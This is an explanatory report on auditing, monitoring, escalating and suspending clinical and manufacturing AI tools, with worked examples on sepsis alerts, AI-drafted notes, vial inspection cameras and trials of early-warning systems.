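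Performance can differ widely between subgroups even when the overall figure looks fine. In Tuttle's data, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the 35% has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the gap is too wide to be chance. It doesn't necessarily mean the model is unfair to young people, because sepsis was ten times rarer among them and the model raised false alarms for fewer than 1% of those without it, compared with 32% of the older patients. A lower threshold for young patients might catch more of their cases without causing too many false alarms.

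The measured differences by race were small. The model caught 63% of cases among white patients and 60% among Black patients, but the second figure comes from only 77 cases and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A moderate gap is therefore still possible, even though the data cover nearly 32,000 visits at three hospitals. Pooling several years of data would reduce the uncertainty, if the model hasn't changed during that time.

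### When monitoring misleads

Monitoring is supposed to detect drift, but average accuracy can hide it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2022 study in which a model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, worsened while its ability to rank patients stayed about the same. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% now develop sepsis only 10% of the time, the model may still rank them correctly, but an alert set at 20% will go off too often.

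To catch this, the auditor can group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's prediction with what happened. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, from 2021, proposes treating every new patient as a test of the model, though it says the method needs more research. A small hospital will learn slowly this way because it has few cases. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift every week and found none, but they had about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, while a hospital with 400 cases a year has about eight a week. A small hospital can learn faster from figures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients or the share of scores calculated without a recent blood test.

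Changes in coding can look like drift. Suppose a hospital starts to record milder infections as sepsis, perhaps because payment rules have changed, and its recorded cases rise from 50 to 65 per 1,000 patients. If the model flags none of the 15 extra cases, its measured sensitivity drops from 60% to 46%, even though it flags the same patients as before. The auditor can guard against this by checking the model against a fixed clinical definition of sepsis as well as the billing codes. If accuracy falls against the codes but not against the fixed definition, the model is probably not at fault.

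A more awkward problem is that effective treatment can make a model look less accurate. In the original invented hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model flags 120 patients, 30 of them correctly. Suppose nurses respond quickly and antibiotics prevent sepsis in 10 of those 30. The records now show 20 correct alerts out of 120 and 40 cases in total, so the positive predictive value appears to be 17% instead of 25%, and the sensitivity 50% instead of 60%. A hospital might retrain or abandon the model because of this apparent decline, which grows as staff prevent more cases.

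In a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon measured this effect in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and the apparent positive predictive value by about 65%, even though the model hadn't changed.

When a model's alerts change how patients are treated, a hospital can audit the model in several ways, each with drawbacks. It can hide the output for some randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them. This keeps the alerts from affecting the result, but it is hard to justify once staff depend on them. The hospital can instead track outcomes such as deaths, but deaths may fall because of the season, or fail to fall because staff don't trust a good model. It can also add treatment to the model as another input, but this may make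 predictions worse, because the model learns that treated patients are at high risk even though the treatment then lowers that risk.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. Suppose the alerts raised the number of patients who get early antibiotics from 60 to 100 per 1,000, and early antibiotics prevent one case for every four patients treated. The 40 extra treatments then prevented 10 cases. Adding these to the 20 correct alerts gives 30 correct alerts out of 120, or 25%. The total rises to 50 cases, of which the model missed 20, so its sensitivity is 60%, and both percentages match the model's true performance.

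This estimate depends heavily on knowing what the treatment does. If the hospital believed that antibiotics had prevented only five cases, it would estimate sensitivity at 56%. Doctors also choose whom to treat, so untreated patients are a poor guide to what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, and no test can show that the analysis has accounted for every difference between the two groups. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet work for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

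If the model affects care only through its alerts, it doesn't change what happens to patients who get no alert, so the hospital can track their sepsis rate without this problem. In the example, 20 of these 880 patients develop sepsis, or 23 per 1,000. If the rate rose to 34 per 1,000, successful treatment of flagged patients couldn't explain the increase.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only after a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They are somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis stayed at its historical level after version 2 arrived. But the rate could also have stayed steady because the alerts prevented some cases while prompting orders that added others to the count.

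### Auditing AI-written notes

A consultation note has no single correct version, so clinicians have to compare the software's draft with a recording or transcript. They look for invented statements, omissions, wrong details (such as the left knee instead of the right) and statements credited to the wrong person, and grade each error by the harm it could do. Signal 1, the monitoring company that works with Inova and Mount Sinai, told TechTarget that a generative tool might be assessed on whether its output is complete and supported by the source. Auditing the signed note instead of the draft measures the combined work of the software and the doctor, which is what matters to the next reader.

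Doctors' corrections are easier to collect but give incomplete information about how a tool performs. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says clinicians often have to correct AI-drafted notes (TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*). A fall in corrections could mean the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them.

Clinicians can't read enough notes to detect most changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had doubled the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, they would need to check about 1,140 notes from before the update and 1,140 from after it. A second language model is therefore an attractive checker, but the hospital first has to measure how well its judgments match those of clinicians.

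Simple percentage agreement is close to useless for judging a checker when errors are rare. Suppose clinicians find serious errors in 50 of 1,000 notes. A checker that passes every note agrees with them 95% of the time. A second checker that catches 30 of the 50 bad notes and wrongly flags 30 good ones also agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0 for the first checker and about 0.52 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. The hospital should also report the share of errors caught, measured on errors that arose naturally, because constructed ones tend to be easier to catch.

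Even a mediocre checker can save work if clinicians also sample the notes it passes. Suppose the checker flags 60 of 1,000 notes, and clinicians read all 60 and a quarter of the other 940. They confirm 30 errors in the flagged notes and find five in the 235 others they read. Each of those five represents four errors among the unflagged notes, so the estimated total is 50 errors, give or take 15. A random sample of 295 notes would have a margin of about 21. The gain is modest, and it shrinks if the checker misses the same kinds of error as the software that wrote the notes. The hospital also has to repeat the comparison whenever either model changes.

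### Monitoring a vial camera

Treatment effects don't complicate audits at a drug plant, because inspecting a vial doesn't change whether it is cracked. Staff can also examine a vial as often as they like after a camera rejects it. The main difficulty is that few of the vials the camera accepts are defective.

Suppose a batch has 100,000 vials, 1,000 of them defective, and an inspection camera catches 99% of the defective vials but wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. It rejects about 3,960 vials in total. If a loose lens halves the share of defective vials it catches, the total falls to about 3,470. The plant would notice the drop, but a batch with fewer defective vials could cause a similar one, so the reject rate alone doesn't show whether the camera is missing defects.

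Inspecting 300 accepted vials by hand helps somewhat. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective vial is 79% with the loose lens and 3% with the camera working normally, although the inspector still has to spot the defect. Running a kit of known defects through the camera before each batch is a stronger check. If the kit contains 20 cracked vials, a camera that now misses half of such vials has about a one in a million chance of catching all 20. But the kit doesn't test for types of defect that aren't in it, so the plant needs the hand inspection too.

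For tools that classify text, plants can compare results over time and between sites. The drug company with the underrated packaging deviations did this, but Bhandari, who describes the case, doesn't report how accurate the ratings were afterward.

### How many institutions keep monitoring

Hospitals report more monitoring than outside observers tend to find. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after launch. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 47.4% of hospitals don't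 assess accuracy at all, yet 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said in 2024 that they did. These two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different hospitals or years.

Manufacturers often don't plan for monitoring either. Only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after release, according to a study by Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

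In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) writes that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. He concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. His article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal. Some deployments may also have had mechanisms that the studies didn't report, since researchers often stop writing about a project once it launches.

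Some hospitals clearly do have such mechanisms. One study reviewed by El Arab and colleagues describes consultants giving a second reading to scans that AI had already read, and an investigation into why findings were missed. Another describes staff tracking technical failures and user feedback. But the review found only 18 relevant studies in four databases, few of them about live monitoring and most from wealthy countries. Yesil may well be right more broadly that clinicians' involvement tends to fade after launch.

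Setting up monitoring also takes too long to keep pace with adoption. TechTarget reports that adding AI tools to the monitoring software at Inova took roughly six to eight weeks. If each tool took that long and a dozen new ones arrived each month, staff would be setting up monitoring for about 20 at any time.

### Audits that led to a correction

An audit is worthwhile when it leads someone to fix the tool and the fix works. El Arab and colleagues describe several studies in which monitoring led staff to change the rules for sending scans to a model, replace a model, or retrain one after the patient population changed. Their review doesn't report how much patients benefited, and it notes that trials of monitoring systems are still largely absent.

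The Epic model is probably the best example of a tool that measurably improved after it was corrected. Outside audits exposed its weaknesses, Epic released a version that addressed them, and Wong and colleagues showed that the new version was more accurate on the same patients at all four health systems in their study. The order of events suggests that the audits contributed, but Epic might have rebuilt the model anyway. The study measured accuracy rather than deaths or complications.

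The second version came about four years after the first, and nearly three years later more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. A hospital that audited version 1 in its first year, using the roughly 400 cases it would have seen by then, could have measured the tool's sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. If it had found a sensitivity of 33%, as Michigan did, it would have had ample reason to raise the matter with Epic or turn off the alerts without waiting for a published study.

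## Escalating a single patient or batch

Case escalation starts when an AI tool raises an alarm, or when a person doubts the tool's output and wants a second opinion. Even an accurate alarm helps a patient only if someone responds to it. The table shows how a hospital might handle each kind of escalation with its sepsis model.

| | The model raises an alarm | Someone doubts the model |
|---|---|---|
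| Trigger | The score passes the threshold | The patient looks worse, or better, than the score suggests |
| Recipient | The patient's nurse | The ward doctor, or the rapid response team if the patient looks very ill |
| Time limit | Acknowledge in 5 minutes, examine in 15 | Doctor at the bedside in 30 minutes, team in 5 |
| If nobody answers | The nurse in charge, then the rapid response team | The senior doctor on call, then the rapid response team |
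| Last word | The nurse can close the alert after examining the patient; a doctor decides on treatment | The most senior doctor who has examined the patient |

A rapid response team, usually drawn from intensive care staff, comes to any ward where a patient is getting worse. Boniatti (2016), in *Advances in performance, more benefits... the perspectives of rapid response teams*, says the team should preferably assess the patient within five minutes, and lists staff concern as one reason to call the team. The other times in the table are suggestions.

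This procedure makes it easier to call for help than to cancel a call. A doctor who disagrees with a nurse can decline to start antibiotics but can't send the team away before it has seen the patient. Some visits will be unnecessary, but each takes perhaps ten minutes, while a missed case of sepsis can kill the patient.

Staff will probably need the fallback fairly often. In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, patients wore sensors that sent alerts about heart rate, breathing and temperature to nurses' mobile devices. Nurses responded to 58 of the 78 alerts but recorded "no action taken" for 13 of those, so 33 alerts, or 42%, led to no recorded action. They referred only three to a senior clinician. Some of the 33 may not have needed action, but ward managers and senior nurses also reported poor staffing and sudden changes to their work. A backup on the same short-staffed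 ward can fail for the same reason, so the last call should go to someone based elsewhere.

Muting repeat alerts can also stop the fallback from working. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a model that checks patients every 20 minutes and pages staff when a patient's risk passes a threshold. The software then mutes further pages about that patient for six hours. This spares staff many pages, but if nobody sees the first one, the next may come too late. Starting the six hours only after someone has answered is safer.

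### The alert load

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a prevalence of 2%. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value is 14%, and staff spend 19 hours on the 114 alerts at ten minutes each. The other rows show how the same model might perform at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Staff time | Cases missed |
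|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 19 hours | 4 |
| Middle | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 29% | 7 hours | 8 |
| High | 40% | 99% | 8 | 10 | 45% | 3 hours | 12 |

The low threshold takes 12 more hours than the middle one and catches four more cases, or about three hours per extra case. The middle threshold takes four more hours than the high one and also catches four more cases, or one hour per extra case. An hour is very little time to spend on an early warning of sepsis, and three hours is arguably still not much, provided that staff have the time and that the warning changes what they do.

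The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the low threshold would produce about six alerts a day. If they came at random and one nurse answered them all, a new alert would arrive while she was still with the previous patient about twice a week. In practice, alerts would probably overlap more often, because laboratory results tend to arrive in batches. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examines a British warning score originally designed for paper charts, also suggests that several alerts in quick succession are difficult to handle.

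Alert rates vary widely between real systems. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar (2020) reports that Kaiser Permanente's model in northern California raised one new alert a day for every 35 ward patients and caught 49% of deteriorations. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that ran in a children's intensive care unit in early 2026. It raised 0.21 alerts per patient per day, which would be about seven a day for 35 patients, and caught 73% of critical events between one and 24 hours ahead. Intensive care units have sicker patients and more staff per patient, so they can justify more alerts than an ordinary ward.

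A score can also be useful without an alarm. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, reports that charge nurses use risk information from CHARTwatch, a Canadian system, when they assign patients to nurses. They can give the riskiest patient to an experienced nurse at the start of a shift without interrupting anyone.

### Trials of warnings with a response

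*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef et al., 2014) covered 571 patients on eight wards. An algorithm's alerts either went straight to the rapid response team or stayed hidden. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them. According to Escobar's summary, hospital stays were shorter with the alerts, but deaths in hospital didn't change. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of about six percentage points in transfers either way, so its null result is not strong evidence that alerts don't work.

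Kaiser Permanente built a much more elaborate response and introduced it at 19 hospitals from 2016 onward. Hospital staff didn't see the scores. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, a specially trained nurse working remotely reviewed the record and called the rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and contacted their doctor, who could start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse kept monitoring the patient and checked that the hospital followed the procedure. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

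Because the hospitals joined at different times, Escobar could compare flagged patients at hospitals running the programme with patients who would have triggered an alert elsewhere. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the flagged patients had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Mortality among patients who didn't trigger an alert stayed about the same, so the extra attention to flagged patients apparently didn't harm the others.

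The hospitals mostly joined in an order that suited the programme's staff rather than at random, so other changes could explain some of the benefit. Escobar adjusted for trends over time but couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. The programme also had no clear effect on how often staff measured vital signs or which treatments they gave, so it is unclear why more patients survived.

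### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN, the model in a more recent trial, estimates risk from the way nurses document their work. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more comments than hospital policy requires. Every hour, the software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's nurses and doctors can all see on the patient list, without interrupting anyone.

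In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or continue usual care. The trial lasted a year in each of two health systems. The peer-reviewed version of this preprint is Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025). The table gives the preprint's counts of patients whose first bad event was a death, sepsis or an unexpected move to intensive care.

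| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower (22% to 47%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower (0.7% to 13.9%) |
| Unexpected move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher (9% to 43%) |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions didn't differ significantly. The preprint's abstract reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but its average stays of 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without it give a reduction of 8.6%.

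NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, and calculates that the system avoided one death for every 250 patients. These raw rates probably overstate the benefit because the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and patients are more likely to die in intensive care. The adjusted result accounts for this difference and implies about one death avoided for every 300 patients. That would still be an excellent result for a system that displays a coloured icon.

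Counting only the first event also means that a patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later counts as a transfer rather than a death. CONCERN patients moved to intensive care more often, so more of their deaths could have gone uncounted. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. The CONCERN group had about 58 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rate. If all 58 of those patients had died, the group's mortality would have been 0.72%, still below the usual-care group's 0.95%.

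The trial excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Both health systems were in cities in the north-eastern US. The model depends heavily on how nurses document care, so a hospital with different charting habits should test it before expecting the same result.

### Newer studies of automatic alerts

The Epic Deterioration Index predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care. According to The Hospitalist, it is the most frequently used automated warning system of its kind. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest-risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced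 the system, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

This study compared patients before and after a change, so it is weaker evidence than the CONCERN trial. The odds of death fell by about 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so differences between the patients explain some of the improvement. Other changes in care may explain some of the rest.

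*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) examined the same score at one academic hospital with a better comparison. Crossing a score threshold triggered an alert and a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alerts. Among the 963 patients analyzed, the risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or very large.

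In the study at the academic hospital, fewer escalations counted as a success, while RWJBarnabas had more rapid response calls and CONCERN units sent more patients to intensive care. All three results could be good, because an early visit can make an emergency call unnecessary or get a patient into intensive care in time. The number of escalations helps a hospital plan staffing, but the hospital needs to count deaths to know whether patients are better off.

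### How much the model contributes

None of these studies separates the benefit of the model from that of the response. Kaiser introduced both at once, and its programme was associated with fewer deaths even though the model missed about half of deteriorations. The RWJBarnabas researchers think staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the team probably all contributed. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

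CONCERN is the best evidence that information can help without a new response procedure, because the escalation rules were the same in both groups of the Rossetti trial. But those hospitals already had rules and staff to follow them, so the same icon might do little on a ward where nobody comes when a nurse calls.

An alert that staff ignore is unlikely to help. Escobar describes a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a simple score based on vital signs. The automated score had no effect on intensive care admissions or deaths in hospital. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and nurses on the wards largely ignored the score. They might have taken notice of a more accurate model, but the study can't show that.

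Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three AI scores and three simpler ones on past records from seven hospitals. Such a study can show which score ranks patients best, but not whether a better ranking would have saved anyone. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, argues that success may depend on the whole path from measurement to treatment, not only on the algorithm's accuracy.

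A trial could isolate the effect of the response by using the same model at every hospital and sending its alerts to ward nurses at some and to a dedicated team at others. Suppose 20% of flagged patients die when ward nurses respond and 18.4% die when a team responds, a relative reduction half as large as Kaiser's. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 9,500 flagged patients in each group if their outcomes were independent, and more in practice because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Kaiser recorded 15,487 stays with an alert in two and a half years of its programme, so a large health system could probably run such a trial.

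Isolating the model's effect would be harder because two models flag different patients. A fair trial would have to count deaths among all ward patients, and deaths are much rarer among them than among flagged patients.

### Disagreeing with the score or a senior doctor

A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill should call for help even if the score is low. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, note that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine measurements. They argue that accepting worry as a reason to call the rapid response team lets nurses act on that intuition. Writing the worry down may not be enough, because doctors may never read it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, from the CONCERN project, points out that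 staff rarely view these notes.

Worry can't replace the model, though. In the children's intensive care unit that tested P-WIN, clinicians who met routinely to identify children at risk caught 23% of critical events, while the model caught 73%. The safest rule is to examine a patient if either the score is high or a nurse is worried, even if the other is reassuring. This leads to more visits than either trigger alone, so the hospital has to count them when it estimates the workload.

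CONCERN could also reinforce a mistake. If a green icon leads a nurse to check a patient less often, the model receives fewer signs of concern and the icon is more likely to stay green. The trial doesn't show that this happened, but a hospital could watch for it by tracking how often nurses check patients with green icons.

Disagreement between colleagues is often harder to handle. In the training session's example, a confused 84-year-old's score stayed low because a drug was slowing her heart. A junior doctor suspects sepsis, but the senior doctor on call trusts the score and wants to wait until morning. The junior should explain why the score is misleading and ask the senior to come and examine her. If the senior refuses, the junior should call the rapid response team without needing permission.

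Whoever comes to review the patient should examine her before hearing the score or either doctor's opinion, since a wrong score can mislead experienced doctors too. The senior doctor still makes the final decision on treatment, but only after someone has examined the patient. If two senior doctors disagree, the one who has seen her should normally decide.

Staff also need protection when they override a score. At the low threshold in the alert-load example, 98 of 114 alerts are false, so nurses would be right to dismiss about 86% of them. If the hospital investigates only wrong dismissals, the safest choice for a nurse is to call a doctor every time. At 15 minutes a call, the 98 false alerts would then take about 25 hours of doctors' time.

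A written policy can promise that nobody will be disciplined just because an override turned out badly. Reviewers should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time and whether they examined the patient. Staff who call for help unnecessarily need the same protection, or they will hesitate next time. The policy shouldn't protect someone who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient, except perhaps where the hospital had left one nurse to answer three alarms at once.

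There is little direct evidence on whether such protection changes what staff do. In the Kaiser study, Escobar couldn't identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when, so the study can't show how often they overruled the model or how often they were right to. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues report that nurses and doctors who used CONCERN felt it made them more aware of patients' condition, but this doesn't show whether they felt free to disagree with it. A hospital could learn more by asking its nurses anonymously when they last doubted a score, whom they told and what happened than by asking whether they feel supported.

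### Undecided vials and unusual runs of rejects

In a drug plant, the safe fallback is to wait, because a vial can stay in a locked tray until someone answers.

When a camera marks a vial "undecided", as draft Annex 22 would allow, the machine should divert it to a tray separate from the accepted and rejected vials. A trained inspector then examines it by eye without knowing which defect the camera suspected. At ten seconds a vial, inspecting the 1,000 undecided vials in the earlier example takes just under three hours. Ideally, the inspector should finish by the end of the shift, while engineers can still check the line for a fault. If no inspector is available, the tray stays locked and the plant can't release the batch.

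The inspector makes the final decision on a single vial, but must reject it if unsure. The plant also has to limit how many people can inspect it. Suppose each inspector passes a defective vial 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the plant accepts any vial that at least one of three inspectors passes, it will accept about 49% of the defective vials they examine. A second opinion is useful here only if a rejection by either inspector is final.

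Operators also need to know when rejected vials are a sign of a wider problem. The camera in the monitoring example normally rejects about 40 vials in every 1,000. If the plant stopped the line whenever a block of 1,000 had 60 or more rejects, chance alone would stop about one batch in nine. A limit of 65 would reduce that to about one in 100. If the share of defective vials suddenly rose from 1% to 4%, each block would have about a 70% chance of reaching 65. At 240 vials a minute, a block takes about four minutes, so the operator would probably learn of the problem within ten minutes.

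The operator should be able to stop the line without asking anyone. They then lock away every vial filled since the last satisfactory check, which would be 7,200 vials if the checks are half an hour apart, and call the line supervisor and the quality unit. An engineer and an inspector examine the rejected vials. If the cracks are real, the cause may be a bad delivery of glass or a worn conveyor. If the vials are good, the camera is probably at fault, and the plant has to escalate the fault as an incident as well as investigate the batch.

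The plant records a deviation in either case, and the quality unit decides when the line can restart and what happens to the locked vials. The unit might have inspectors examine all 7,200 by hand, which would take 20 hours at ten seconds each, or reject them without further inspection. If nobody from the quality unit answers, the line stays stopped. Production managers will be under pressure to restart, because every hour of delay means 14,400 fewer vials, so the procedure should state that they can't restart the line themselves.

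## Reporting incidents and suspending a tool

Escalation starts when someone suspects the tool itself is at fault. If an AI-drafted note leaves out an allergy, correcting that note protects one patient, but the software may have made the same mistake with others. So staff should report anything that could happen again to another patient or batch, without waiting to be sure of the cause.

### From first report to return to service

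No regulator prescribes a single procedure for this. The time limits below are suggestions for a tool in the top risk tier.

| Step | What people do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Call one number, day or night, and describe what they saw | At once |
| Preserve records | Copy outputs, logs and version details, and stop automatic deletion | 1 hour |
| Contain | Switch off the tool, or the part that is failing | 1 hour |
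| Find others affected | List every patient or batch the fault could have reached | 24 hours |
| Decide on suspension | Confirm, narrow or lift the emergency measures | Next morning |
| Notify outside bodies | Tell the vendor and any regulator | Legal deadline |
| Find the cause | Reproduce the fault | None |
| Retest | Repeat the relevant part of the original validation | Before restarting |
| Resume | Restart on one ward or line, with extra checks | 1 to 2 weeks |

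Staff should switch the tool off first if patients are in danger, then copy its records before anyone repairs it, because a reboot or a vendor's quick fix can erase the evidence. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that automatic logs may lack the clinical context needed to reproduce an error. The person who noticed the problem should therefore write down how the patient looked, what else was going on and what staff did next.

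A hospital can contain a problem without fully suspending the tool. It might turn off one feature, stop using the tool on one ward, or go back to the previous version if the contract requires the vendor to keep it available.

### Who can switch a tool off at night

The nurse in charge of a ward should be able to stop the use of a tool there, and the nursing supervisor or senior doctor on call should be able to suspend it across the hospital until morning. An IT engineer on call carries out the order but doesn't need to agree with it. Only the tool's clinical owner can restart it, with the committee's approval if the tool is in the top tier. The hospital should rehearse a shutdown once or twice a year, since it may discover that only the vendor can switch the tool off and that the vendor is unavailable outside office hours.

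The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects safety reports from Pennsylvania hospitals, describes a good response to a failure that didn't involve AI. At about 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a nurse noticed that her pager wasn't receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit and found that none of their pagers worked. She assigned a nurse to watch the central monitor, then checked with the nursing supervisor and called the engineers. The outage affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. The alarms were working again by 12:30 a.m.

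Staff on the other units had presumably taken the silence to mean that their patients were fine. The same could happen when a sepsis model is suspended, so screens should display a message such as "Sepsis alert off since 22:40". While the model is off, nurses can calculate a simple score from vital signs by hand and call a doctor if the score is high. If an AI scribe (note-drafting software) is off, doctors type their own notes, and clinics may have to book fewer patients.

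When a drug plant suspends an inspection tool, it may have no fallback that can keep up with full-speed production. Inspecting 100,000 vials by hand at ten seconds each takes 278 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for about 35 people, so the plant may have to hold its batches.

### A hospital timeline: missing allergies

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI scribe drafts 100 notes an hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The hospital has decided in advance to suspend the scribe if an omission in a note leads to a dangerous prescription, or if staff report the same serious error three times in a week.

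| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:00 | The vendor installs an update. Its notice goes to someone who has left the hospital |
| Tuesday, 11:20 | A doctor sees that a draft lacks a penicillin allergy, adds it and tells nobody |
| Wednesday, 16:10 | A pharmacist stops a penicillin prescription because the patient mentions an allergy. The signed note doesn't include it |
| Wednesday, 16:40 | The safety officer on call finds the allergy in the recording but not in the draft |
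| Wednesday, 16:50 | IT copies the drafts and stops the deletion of recordings |
| Wednesday, 17:00 | The senior doctor on call suspends the scribe |
| Wednesday, 21:00 | A search finds 114 signed notes without an allergy the patient had mentioned. Pharmacists phone the 23 patients with new prescriptions |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The committee confirms the suspension and informs the vendor |
| Friday | The vendor finds that a new instruction told the model to leave out anything "already on file" |
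| Next Thursday | The corrected version passes the hospital's retest |
| Next Friday | One clinic resumes use, and the others follow a week later |

By the time of the suspension, the scribe had drafted 1,900 notes. Patients had mentioned allergies in 570 of those consultations, and the scribe had left them out of 228 drafts. Doctors restored the allergies in half of those drafts. If the first doctor had reported the missing allergy and the hospital had suspended the scribe by noon on Tuesday, about 24 signed notes would have lacked an allergy instead of 114. But one corrected draft didn't meet either limit. A limit of one report for missing allergies would be safer, provided someone can quickly check each report against the recording.

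The incident also gives the hospital test cases. It can run the corrected version on 299 of the 570 recordings. If the drafts include every allergy, the hospital can be 95% confident that the scribe now omits fewer than 1% of allergies. The vendor shouldn't see those recordings before the test.

### A plant timeline: a brighter lamp

In another invented example, a camera inspects vials in batches of 100,000, about 100 of them cracked, and normally catches 99% of the cracked ones. The plant tests the camera monthly with a kit of 20 cracked vials and stops the line if the camera misses two or more. A camera that is working normally would miss that many in less than 2% of tests.

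| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | A technician replaces a failed lamp with a brighter model and doesn't tell the quality unit. Glare now hides some cracks |
| 1–28 | The camera inspects eight batches, and two of them leave the plant |
| 29, 06:00 | The camera misses 6 of the 20 cracked vials in the kit |
| 29, 06:10 | The operator stops the line. The quality unit records a deviation and locks up the other six batches |
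| 29, 09:00 | An engineer copies the images and settings before touching the lamp |
| 30 | With the original type of lamp, the camera catches all 20. The plant sends FDA a field alert |
| 31 | The plant recalls the two batches |
| 33 | The camera catches all 99 vials in a new set of cracked ones |
| 36–41 | The camera reinspects the six locked batches |
| 43 | The quality unit lets normal production resume |

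If the camera was catching only 70% of cracked vials, it passed about 30 per batch instead of one, so the two distributed batches contained about 60. Inspecting 300 accepted vials from a batch by hand would have had only a 9% chance of finding a cracked one. Running the kit before every batch would have revealed the fault after the first batch.

21 CFR 211.192 requires the plant to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, whether or not the batch has left the plant, and to extend the investigation to other batches and products that may be affected. The plant must record its conclusions and any follow-up. The rule sets no deadline, but a company with an approved drug must send FDA a field alert within three working days of learning about certain serious problems in distributed batches, such as a failure to meet specifications. The plant can't delay the alert until it is sure of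 the cause. In the example, the alert is due by day 32.

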